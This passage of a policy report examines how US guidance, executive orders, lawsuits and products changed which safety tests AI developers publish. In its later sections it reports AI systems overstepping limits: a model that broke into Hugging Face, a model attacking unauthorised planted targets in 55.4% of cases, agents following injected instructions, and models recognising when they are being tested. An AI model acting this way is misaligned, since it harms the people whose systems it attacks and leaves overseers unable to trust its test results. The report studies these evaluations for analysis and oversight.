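| Misinformation | The Profile's information integrity risk | Fact-checking a model's output |

The effect on testing therefore depends on how literally NIST reads the instruction. The framework's clearest reference to diversity, equity and inclusion is about who does the work, so NIST could delete it and leave the fairness tests alone. If NIST reads the instruction more broadly, it might remove the fairness item as well. For misinformation, the White House named the framework, but the subject is most prominent in the Profile, a companion document.

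In August 2026, NIST's website still described the revised framework as "in progress", and no draft appears to have come out by early December. The 2023 text remains available with the passages intact. NIST's April 2026 concept note for a new profile on "Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure" keeps the framework's original vocabulary.

It is too early to compare what developers measure before and after the revision of NIST's guidance. Any company that dropped a bias test in 2026 did so while the guidance still recommended one. The company may have been anticipating the revision, but a missing result in one model card would be weak evidence of that, because developers have never reported bias tests consistently.

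Companies also have other reasons to test for bias, such as discrimination law, but those reasons may be getting weaker too. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to deprioritise enforcement against policies that unintentionally disadvantage a group, as in the hiring example.

The evidence of a change in NIST's research agenda is better. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had rewritten its agreement with the outside organisations in its AI safety consortium. The old agreement encouraged them to work on finding and fixing discriminatory behaviour related to gender, race, age and wealth. The new one dropped "AI fairness", "AI safety" and work on labelling synthetic content, and gave priority to reducing "ideological bias". The shift away from fairness was therefore under way four months before the White House, in its Action Plan, ordered any deletions from the framework.

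### From Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in late 2023. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its consortium got a new name in May 2026. CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by October 2026, when NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) came out.

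At least one test survived the first renaming. In January 2025, the Safety Institute published work on agent hijacking, which is prompt injection aimed at AI agents. It tested an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates tasks such as managing email and bank accounts. The strongest attack already in the benchmark succeeded 11% of the time, while the testers' best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

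CAISI later cited this work as its own and called hijacking a key area of focus. It tested for hijacking in its 2025 evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek and in its 2026 evaluation of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The test continued because hijacking was still a danger and fits under either "safety" or "security".

The wider agenda changed more. In late 2024, the Safety Institute and its British counterpart published the Safety Institute's two best-known evaluations, which tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

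| Subject | Published tests in 2024 and January 2025 | Published tests since the June 2025 renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber capabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Biology | Capabilities | Safeguards of GLM-5.2 |
| Software engineering | Yes | Yes |
| Agent hijacking | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese government narratives | No | Yes |
| Cost and adoption | No | Yes, for DeepSeek |
| Discrimination | No | No |

The institute's published pre-release evaluations had never covered fairness, so the last row casts doubt on the claim that the renaming ended federal bias testing of frontier models. Fairness was on the research agenda, and the change removed a plan to measure it. That may matter a great deal in the long run, but it doesn't leave a gap in any series of scores.

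CAISI also continues to test American models, though the public may learn the results from the developer. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI's testers had found an attack on its ChatGPT Agent product that took over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day.

The United Kingdom similarly renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. That July, researchers from the institute and several universities published an experiment on political persuasion with nearly 77,000 participants. The subject seems much closer to the old agenda than to crime or weapons. The researchers had probably started the experiment before the renaming, but the institute didn't abandon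 it.

### Testing Chinese models

The Action Plan is the clearest case of a federal document leading to a new test. In it, the White House ordered the deletions and also told CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points, and to publish evaluations where appropriate. CAISI published such an evaluation ten weeks later.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares DeepSeek's models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on performance, cost, security, adoption and censorship. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those based on the American models. On a set of politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models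 gave four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" answers as the American ones.

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones. Most of its answers therefore didn't repeat such claims, even though CAISI had chosen the questions because they were sensitive. CAISI found a similar gap between languages when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model's "CCP alignment score" was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, so an evaluation only in English would have missed most of the problem.

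Many people would call these misinformation tests, because they measure whether a model spreads false political claims. The Action Plan both removes the word "misinformation" from NIST's framework and calls for this measurement. Federal testing still includes the subject, but the published tests now cover one government's falsehoods, so they couldn't show whether an American model repeats misleading claims about an American election.

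Later evaluations have concentrated on capabilities and security. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that the best Chinese models were about eight months behind the best American ones. It gave the model fixed budgets for agent tasks, such as 500,000 weighted tokens for each software bug. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. These precautions were sensible because a badly configured model could look months further behind than it is.

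CAISI reached mixed conclusions about GLM-5.2. The model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. But it seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese models with open weights. (CAISI points out that anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards anyway.)

The assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 was narrower still. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested only hacking ability. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the model scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models. The two institutes finished the assessment within days of the model's release, so they may have left out political questions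 for lack of time. Still, a year after the Action Plan, the assessment of a major new Chinese model did not include the test that the plan had specifically called for.

DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025. Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, writes that the government tested it within a week but that the results went unpublished for months. If this is right, federal testers were examining Chinese models under the Safety Institute's name, and the later reports partly reflect a decision to publish.

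### A platform for measuring performance

In July 2026, NIST announced a separate testing programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, which a different division runs. According to *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026), data providers and developers take part voluntarily, and NIST tests the models on data that their developers haven't seen. The first phase has only three tasks, one each from quantum science, genomics and public safety, and all of them involve analysing images.

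NIST launched its earlier programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, in 2024 with the different aim of studying what happens when people use AI systems in realistic settings. It combined ordinary model tests with deliberate attacks and user trials. One pilot scenario was a meal planner, which could give a fluent recommendation that was wrong for someone with an allergy.

The new platform measures whether a model does a job well, which relates to "valid and reliable", one of the seven characteristics in the 2023 framework. But a model could score highly on reading genomic images without anyone learning whether its errors fall mainly on one group of patients. NIST could add a test for this in a later phase, since the platform is designed to accept new tasks from outside partners.

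NIST is also giving organisations more freedom to choose what they measure. Its August draft, summarised in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), sets out a four-stage method for building an evaluation around an organisation's own objectives. A bank could use it to design a good test for discrimination, but a bank that doesn't care about discrimination could complete every stage without mentioning it. NIST's draft templates for public AI documentation, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026), may have more effect on what readers see, because a blank field in a standard template is easier to notice than a missing paragraph.

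In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models, but it hadn't released the framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Developers might be running new tests because of the framework's categories, but outsiders would have no list of those categories to compare the tests with.

### "Super intelligence" in place of AI

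On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to use "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the change applies to new letters, websites, reports and policy documents, while existing laws, regulations and contracts keep their wording. The order also adopts the definition of AI already in federal law, so the new term can cover a simple program that recommends films.

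A new legal definition could change which systems AI laws cover, although the new name does not. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a definition and to say whether it should replace the current one, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. If Congress adopted a definition that covered only very capable systems, some ordinary software could fall outside laws that now apply to AI.

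NIST began using the term almost at once. By the end of September, it had retitled a topic page from 2017 *Super intelligence*, but the page still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's November report on a workshop held in May, uses the term "SI incidents". The workshop took place more than four months before the order, and its roughly 400 participants had come to discuss the incidents under the old name.

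#### The new taxonomy of attacks

NIST has published earlier editions of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, so the 9 November draft (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026) is a good place to look for changes deeper than new names. Like the 2025 edition, the draft classifies attacks on AI systems by the type of model, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Much of the abstract repeats the earlier one almost word for word, with "SI systems" in place of "AI systems". The keywords still include "artificial intelligence".

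NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems, which can take actions as well as produce text, and has added a separate index for those attacks. This change in subject would have made sense whatever NIST called the technology, since companies now give agents access to email, code and payments.

The tests seem to predate the new index, since NIST's Safety Institute was already measuring agent hijacking in January 2025, 22 months before this draft. The taxonomy may still help testers by giving each attack a standard label, so that two developers can show they are reporting results for the same attack. It is only a draft, open for comment until 18 December.

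Another November draft could affect measurement more directly. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) covers how to test whether a model makes people more capable, the problem that made the biology trial by Hong and colleagues so hard to interpret. Agreed methods might make results from different companies easier to compare, with or without the phrase "SI-driven."

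So the order has probably not changed any tests so far. But anyone looking for federal guidance on AI now has to search for two terms. Wiley also warns that federal language could diverge from the terms in state laws, international standards and companies' own policies.

### The order on ideological neutrality

The White House added a category the same day it published the Action Plan. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" covers accuracy and honesty about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

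NIST's framework is voluntary, but this order is enforced through federal contracts. A vendor that breaks the required terms can lose its contract and may have to pay the cost of shutting down its system. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic had both offered their products to federal agencies for a dollar, hoping for larger contracts later. Both published evaluations of political bias that autumn.

| | OpenAI, 9 October 2025 | Anthropic, 13 November 2025 |
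|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500 on 100 topics | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics |
| Comparison | Five versions of a question, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative | The same request from opposite political sides |
| Grader | A version of GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| What it grades | Five kinds of bias, from 0 (none) to 1 | Even-handedness, acknowledgement of opposing views, and refusals |
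| Main result | GPT-5 models about 30% less biased than earlier ones | Claude Sonnet 4.5 even-handed in 94% of pairs, and Opus 4.1 in 95% |

OpenAI's five kinds of bias are dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason. Its models showed little bias on neutral questions and more on emotionally charged ones. Strongly liberal prompts produced more bias than strongly conservative ones.

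OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT answers showed any sign of political bias. ChatGPT was handling about 2.5 billion prompts a day that summer, so 0.01% would be 250,000 answers a day. The percentage is low partly because most people ask about things other than politics, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT is biased when the question is political.

Anthropic's method is easier to follow. A tester might ask for an essay on why one party's healthcare policy is better, then request the same for the other party. If the model writes three persuasive paragraphs for one side and a short list of caveats for the other, the pair counts as uneven. Since a model could treat both sides equally by refusing both requests, Anthropic reports refusal rates separately, at 3% for Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Opus 4.1.

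Anthropic tested its competitors too. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness and xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, followed by GPT-5 at 89% and Meta's Llama 4 at 66%. The differences among the top four are mostly too small to mean much. If each pair were an independent yes-or-no result, the margin of error on the difference between two scores of about 95% would be:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.95 × 0.05/1,350) ≈ 0.016

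A gap of one point could therefore easily be chance, while the gaps to GPT-5 and Llama 4 are much too large for that.

A bigger concern is that each company used its own model as the judge. Anthropic checked this by having GPT-5 grade the same answers, and the two graders agreed on 92% of them. Human raters agreed with each other 85% of the time. But two models trained on similar text could make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are right. Neither evaluation measures truth-seeking very well, because a model that treated a true claim and a false one equally generously could still score well on even-handedness.

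#### Did the order cause the evaluations?

OpenAI published 11 weeks after the order and Anthropic 16 weeks after it, which is consistent with the order having influenced them. Both companies also had a commercial reason to show that their models were neutral. The administration had put pressure on Anthropic specifically. In October, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused it of trying to bring in "woke AI" through state regulation.

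However, the companies were working on political bias before July. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, already described a comparison of paired political prompts. OpenAI had told its models to take an objective point of view in its February 2025 Model Spec, and described its evaluation as the result of months of work. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April, it acknowledged that leading models had historically leaned left and reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated topics, down from 7% for an earlier model.

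(Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 9% for Llama 4. A developer that reported only its own figure would look considerably better than one that relied on Anthropic's.)

The order therefore probably didn't give the companies the idea, but it plausibly affected when they published, how much detail they gave and how prominently they presented the results. General political pressure may explain more than the order's text does, because companies could see the new administration's leanings well before July, and the White House didn't explain how agencies should apply the principles until 11 December, after both evaluations had come out.

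That guidance may have a more lasting effect than the order's first few months did. Agencies must now ask vendors of language models for basic documentation, which can include a model card or system card, and they can ask for evaluation results when they need more detail. Developers that want federal customers therefore have a continuing reason to test for political bias, but the guidance gives them no comparable reason to test whether their models treat job applicants of different ages equally.

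## Tests that appear or disappear without a change of category

OpenAI and Anthropic were working on political bias before the White House made neutrality a condition of federal contracts. Many other tests have an even weaker link to any framework. OpenAI kept the same categories in its *Preparedness Framework* between October 2025 and September 2026, but in that period it began publishing tests of emotional reliance, of how its models treat teenagers, and of whether a model stays within the limits of its task.

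Developers add some of these tests because of incidents and lawsuits, and others because of new products. They also drop tests that have become too easy, and sometimes measure things because their researchers are interested in them.

### Emotional reliance and mental health

OpenAI named emotional reliance as a concern in GPT-4o's system card in August 2024, but published no score for it. On 26 August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. The same day, OpenAI acknowledged that its systems had sometimes not behaved as intended in sensitive situations.

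On 27 October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety testing for future models. It already tested for suicide and self-harm. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, describes two new tests. One checks whether a model's answers encourage unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT, and the other covers conversations where a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI also ran both tests on the August version of GPT-5, which it had released before the tests existed.

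| Share of answers that complied with OpenAI's policies | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health (new test) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Self-harm, user states an intention | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, user asks for instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

OpenAI built the new tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, so a low first score was almost guaranteed, which helps explain why the gains look so large. Its clinicians found a smaller improvement when they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, with 39% fewer undesirable answers about mental health and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

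OpenAI had begun this work before the lawsuit. About three weeks earlier, it wrote in GPT-5's system card that it was developing better benchmarks for emotional distress. On the day of the lawsuit, it reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, so it must have had some way of measuring them. The lawsuit may well have affected how soon OpenAI published its tests and how firmly it committed to repeating them.

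A framework is a less likely cause. NIST's Profile had included emotional attachment under "human–AI configuration" since July 2024, and the EU Code had mentioned public mental health since July 2025, but OpenAI's announcement refers to neither document. Emotional reliance is also far below the *Preparedness Framework*'s bar for severe harm. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that autumn, so this would be about 1.2 million people.

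Still, OpenAI named the harms before it tested for them. Its staff wrote what they call taxonomies, detailed guides to each kind of sensitive conversation and how a model should respond, and then used them to track performance. These taxonomies shaped the tests, but they were working documents for OpenAI's own staff rather than a risk framework.

### Six tests for users under 18

In December 2025, OpenAI added rules for teenagers to its Model Spec. Curry (2025) reported in *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* that lawmakers and bereaved parents had been pressuring the company. In June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states, as Harvey (2026) reported in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

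The first test results for users under 18 appeared on 6 August 2026 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for updated versions of its models. Twelve days later, the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, for 13- to 17-year-olds. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI launches default ChatGPT for teens, as legal scrutiny mounts*, noted that OpenAI was facing lawsuits and a Federal Trade Commission investigation at the time. The launch matches the timing of the tests better than any single legal event does, but OpenAI might not have built the product without the legal pressure.

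The tests cover sexual content, self-harm, gore, eating disorders, emotional reliance, and a combined category of age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80.8% on eating disorders, up from 63.5% for the model it replaced, yet OpenAI wrote that it found no statistically significant differences between the models. A 17-point gap would normally be significant with only about 50 independent prompts per model, so either the test has very few prompts or OpenAI's wording is imprecise. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra had improved on Sol in all six areas.

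An outside test was much less favourable. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October, rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" after testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay. But when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, the parent accounts received no alerts. OpenAI's six tests couldn't have revealed this, because they measure what the model writes, and the alerts are a separate part of the product.

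Incidents are better at prompting tests for harms that people already worry about than at revealing new ones. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, drew up six categories of risk to children from expert guidelines, then searched two databases of AI incidents for risks the categories had missed. Most of the 90 relevant incidents fitted the six categories, which Kong attributes to the databases' focus on extreme cases.

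Kong then used incidents involving schoolwork to write 65 unsafe prompts, more than half of them about cheating. Three versions of Meta's Llama Guard classifier flagged only 48–51% of the prompts. Llama Guard has no label that covers cheating, which probably explains much of the low rate.

### Tests that came with browsing and tools

Instructions hidden in a web page became a danger when companies let models browse the web, open email and act on what they found. They are no danger to a chatbot that reads only what its user types. OpenAI's system card for Operator, a web-browsing agent released in January 2025, already reported tests of this kind of attack, known as prompt injection.

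OpenAI added more tests as its products gained features. It introduced its current image tests with ChatGPT Agent in 2025. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has sections on accidental data destruction and on whether a model asks for confirmation while operating a computer. For Astra, OpenAI simulated workplace software, including email and sales applications, and gave the models ambiguous instructions. Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases, compared with 3.4% for Astra. When the models also received a policy on when to ask the user first, the rates were 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra.

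Products explain the timing and content of these tests better than framework categories do. NIST's Profile had covered information security for six months when Operator came out, but a heading that general wouldn't lead a developer to test purchase confirmations in one year rather than another.

### The test built after the Hugging Face break-in

The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 had been attempting difficult problems from ExploitGym, an academic benchmark of hacking ability. Each problem has a "flag", a hidden piece of text that proves the model has broken into its assigned target. OpenAI later turned the hardest problems into a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope:

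1. Testers give the model a problem that is extremely difficult or impossible.
2. They plant a second flag in the infrastructure around the problem, which the model has no permission to attack. This flag still takes considerable effort to reach, but less than the assigned one.
3. They count how often the model makes a substantial attack on the unauthorised target.

At maximum reasoning effort and without the usual safeguards, Sol attacked the planted target 55.4% of the time. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately 1.3% of the time. (In its launch announcement, OpenAI gives a figure of 48% for Sol and the same zero for Astra.)

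OpenAI warns that the test uses only two kinds of planted target, so a score of zero doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary. In a different simulation, the UK's AI Security Institute did see Astra attack targets outside its task. That test also followed real events, in which models had attacked open-source software projects.

The break-in also led to a test of communication between agents. OpenAI gave models a browsing task and left a simulated message board for them to find, with posts encouraging them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time, while Astra read some of the board but followed none of the instructions.

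OpenAI's Research Categories had included "undermining safeguards" since April 2025, and an authorised-scope test would fit reasonably well there. But OpenAI built this one only after the break-in. It had published results by 3 September, months before any sign of its revised framework. Writing a test for a specific failure is evidently much quicker than agreeing on a new framework.

### When models outgrow a test

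A test is saturated when scores are so high that it can no longer distinguish between models. One of the two prompt injection tests that OpenAI retired with Astra used attacks hidden in data from connected services. A month earlier, the four models in OpenAI's results for this test had all scored between 99.8% and 100%. To detect a difference as small as 0.2 percentage points, a test would need roughly this many prompts per model:

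1.96² × (0.998 × 0.002) / 0.002² ≈ 1,900

OpenAI had introduced a harder set of tests in July that uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to look for weaknesses. On hidden instructions in outside material, the models' success rate rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra, so the replacement tests are nearly saturated too. A benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, leaves more room for improvement. With 15 attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

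OpenAI also replaced its older "Standard" evaluations of disallowed content with "Production Benchmarks", which use difficult examples from real conversations.

Past scores, the developer's stated reason and any replacement test help to distinguish a test dropped for saturation from one dropped with its category. Before a saturated test disappears, several models should have scored close to the maximum. The developer usually gives saturation as the reason and introduces a harder test of the same danger. When OpenAI dropped its persuasion tests, by contrast, models could still have scored higher on all of them, no harder test followed, and the whole category was removed at once.

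In October 2025, OpenAI's table of Production Benchmarks had 13 rows, including personal data, where the newer model scored 90.8%, and threatening harassment, where it scored 70.6%. The equivalent table in August 2026 has eight rows, with none for either subject. Models may have reached the maximum score in between, or OpenAI may have merged the tests into broader ones. The *Preparedness Framework* has never had a category for either subject, so a deleted category cannot explain the change. Someone tracking privacy still can't follow the personal data score from one table to the next, much as if a category had been deleted.

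OpenAI believes HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling", where remaining differences are mostly noise, even though Astra scored only 58.3 out of 100. OpenAI recommends a newer version for tracking progress but still reports the old one.

Developers also have good reason to keep running saturated tests, because models can get worse. Three consecutive models in the August table scored 100% on hate, and the next scored 96.5%. That score would fit two failures on a 57-prompt test, so the fall could easily be chance. But if OpenAI had retired the test after the third perfect score, nobody outside the company would have seen any change. OpenAI keeps old jailbreaks to check that new models still resist them, so a test dropped from the system card may still be in use.

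Tests of behaviour can also become less informative because models recognise them. In simulated coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI saw still more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra. When models reason about how a test will be graded, OpenAI suggests treating the results much like those from tests the models saw in training. A perfect score on the planted-flag test could therefore mean that Astra is well behaved, or that it worked out what the testers wanted.

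### Anthropic's cyber and welfare tests

Anthropic's October 2024 policy listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate further but set no threshold for it. The company's main policy still has no cyber threshold, but Anthropic has tested for the capability anyway. The May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reported results from hacking challenges involving websites, cryptography and simulated networks, and Anthropic reported cyber results again for Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

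The law eventually gave the tests a formal category. In 2025 Anthropic signed the EU Code, which covers cyber offence, and that December it included the same risk in its framework for California's law. By then it had been publishing the tests for months, so the legal categories can help explain why Anthropic continues them but not why it started.

Model welfare is even further from the usual lists, which cover harm to people. Anthropic announced a research programme in April 2025 on whether anything could be good or bad for the models themselves, and included a welfare assessment in the Opus 4 card a month later. Testers offered the model pairs of tasks and recorded which it chose. It tended to avoid harmful tasks. They also looked for apparent distress in its conversations. Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation, interviewed the model.

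These results are hard to interpret. Anthropic says it is deeply uncertain whether its models have any welfare, and a model's choice of task may simply reflect its training. Welfare would not qualify under OpenAI's rule that a Tracked Category must be measurable. Anthropic still published a welfare assessment and repeated it for later models. Measurability may therefore determine which harms get thresholds, but researchers can still study a question when they don't know how to measure the answer.

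OpenAI has also started measuring monitorability, meaning how well people or other models can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. The Astra card has a long section on it and reports a substantial decrease from earlier models. Monitorability isn't a Tracked Category, though it is relevant to two Research Categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards.

### How long do such tests last?

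Most of these tests are too new to judge. The table covers the ones above whose history is reasonably clear.

| Subject | First published results | Still reported in | Later category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance and mental health (OpenAI) | October 2025 | October 2026 | None in its frontier policy |
| Users under 18 (OpenAI) | August 2026 | October 2026 | None in its frontier policy |
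| Authorised scope (OpenAI) | September 2026 | October 2026 | None so far; policy under revision |
| Prompt injection (OpenAI) | January 2025 | October 2026, with newer tests | None in its frontier policy |
| Cyber capabilities (Anthropic) | By May 2025 | February 2026 | Only in legal compliance documents |
| Model welfare (Anthropic) | May 2025 | February 2026 | None |

The October 2026 entries come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. The addendum has a section on the planted-flag test, but OpenAI's update on two other models earlier that month doesn't. A test missing from one card may return in the next.

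OpenAI's emotional reliance tests have already lasted longer than its published persuasion tests, which ran from August 2024 to February 2025, even though only persuasion had its own harm category. OpenAI has promised to repeat the emotional reliance tests, and the lawsuits give it a reason to do so. Automated conversations also cost much less than surveys of thousands of people.

Some earlier work, such as Anthropic's sabotage reports and Google's research on manipulation, did lead to a category. In both cases, the company's researchers were already studying a danger that could plausibly become catastrophic. It is much harder to argue that eating disorders or a mistaken purchase could become catastrophic, so tests for them will probably remain outside frontier policies however long developers keep running them.

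Without a threshold, a bad result has no set consequence. In August 2026, Sol scored 90.1% on simulated conversations about self-harm, down from 96.7% for the model it was replacing, and OpenAI considered the drop statistically significant. OpenAI released Sol anyway, because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and promised to keep monitoring. The decision may have been reasonable, but OpenAI hadn't published any score that would have required it to withhold the model.

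## What surveys of model cards and benchmarks find

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish unusually detailed model cards, so their tests are a poor guide to what developers in general measure. Several groups of researchers have counted what many more developers report, and they agree that most report little about social harms. The groups disagree about which companies do best and which harms get the least attention, and much of this disagreement comes from the categories each group chose.

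### How many model cards describe risks?

Hugging Face hosts models that anyone can download, along with cards written by the people who uploaded them. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) searched all 461,181 cards that were on the site in July 2024 for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects. Only 64,116 (14%) had one. In about 85% of those, the section contained no real information about risk, nearly always because the developer had left the template text in place.

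About 2% of the cards (9,668) named any risks. Many developers had copied their text from other cards. The 9,668 cards mentioned risks 37,401 times, but Rao and colleagues were left with only 2,863 distinct risks after removing duplicates and merging similar entries.

The share was higher in October 2022, when 13–16% of cards named risks (the paper gives two different totals for that year). The number of cards on the site then grew 14-fold, while the number that named risks roughly doubled. Rao and colleagues suspect that many of the new cards belong to modified versions of existing models, whose developers reuse the original text. The percentage could therefore have fallen without any developer reporting less.

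*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a smaller study, examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found safety evaluations in about 65% and material on bias and fairness in about 60%, though the treatment was often superficial. By contrast, a random sample of 100 cards from Rao and colleagues' collection would contain about 14 with any risk section, and almost never more than 30. The 100 cards in the smaller study were therefore probably much better documented than a typical upload. More than 90% of them included evaluation metrics, which also suggests this.

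*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the use of safety-related keywords in open-weight model cards depends more on the developer than on the model's popularity. Meta's and Google's cards use many of these words, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models tend to use few. Keyword counts are a weak measure of testing because a sentence like "may generate harmful content" can count as much as a table of results. The paper also criticises developers for relying on such disclaimers without describing how the model was tested.

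### The risks that developers name

Rao and colleagues compared the risks in model cards with two other collections. The MIT Risk Repository contained 967 risks at the time, taken from 43 frameworks written mostly by researchers. The AI Incident Database contained 869 incidents, based on news reports, in which AI had caused harm or failed. GPT-4o was used to sort the model card risks into the repository's seven categories, and its labels matched human labels for 84% of a sample of 50.

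| Category | Model cards | Researchers' frameworks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity; technical failures and limitations | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

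(The first row combines two categories. Discrimination and toxicity make up 44% of the risks in model cards and 27% of incidents.)

In model cards, developers mostly name problems they can see while building a model, such as errors on texts longer than 128 tokens, and rarely mention what other people might do with it. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 15% of recorded incidents, but all malicious use accounts for 4% of the risks in model cards.

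But the incident database isn't a reliable measure of how common each harm is. A scam that uses a fake video makes a good news story, while a gradual loss of jobs or rise in electricity use may never appear as an "incident", so Rao and colleagues describe researchers' attention to these slower harms as forward-looking. Developers can also name a risk without measuring it, for example by warning that a model may be biased without testing it for bias.

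The choice of taxonomy strongly affected the results. Rao and colleagues also sorted the same model card risks with a Google DeepMind taxonomy, which has no category for technical failures. GPT-4o put many of those failures under "representation and toxicity" instead, and that category's share rose to more than 62%, compared with 44% for the closest category in the MIT taxonomy. A reader who saw only the DeepMind analysis would think developers were far more concerned about bias.

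Images, audio and video receive little attention under both taxonomies. In the 2024 cards, only 9% of the risks involved non-text inputs, and 17% involved non-text outputs. Rao and colleagues note that Weidinger and other DeepMind researchers identified this gap in safety evaluation in 2023.

### Social impact reporting since 2022

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) looked for evaluations rather than warnings in the model cards, system cards, technical reports, blog posts and other documents that developers published with 186 models. They scored each model from 0 to 3 on seven subjects. A vague mention scored 1, and a concrete result with little explanation scored 2. A score of 3 required enough detail about the method for a reader to understand the result properly. Two annotators scoring the same item agreed 85% of the time.

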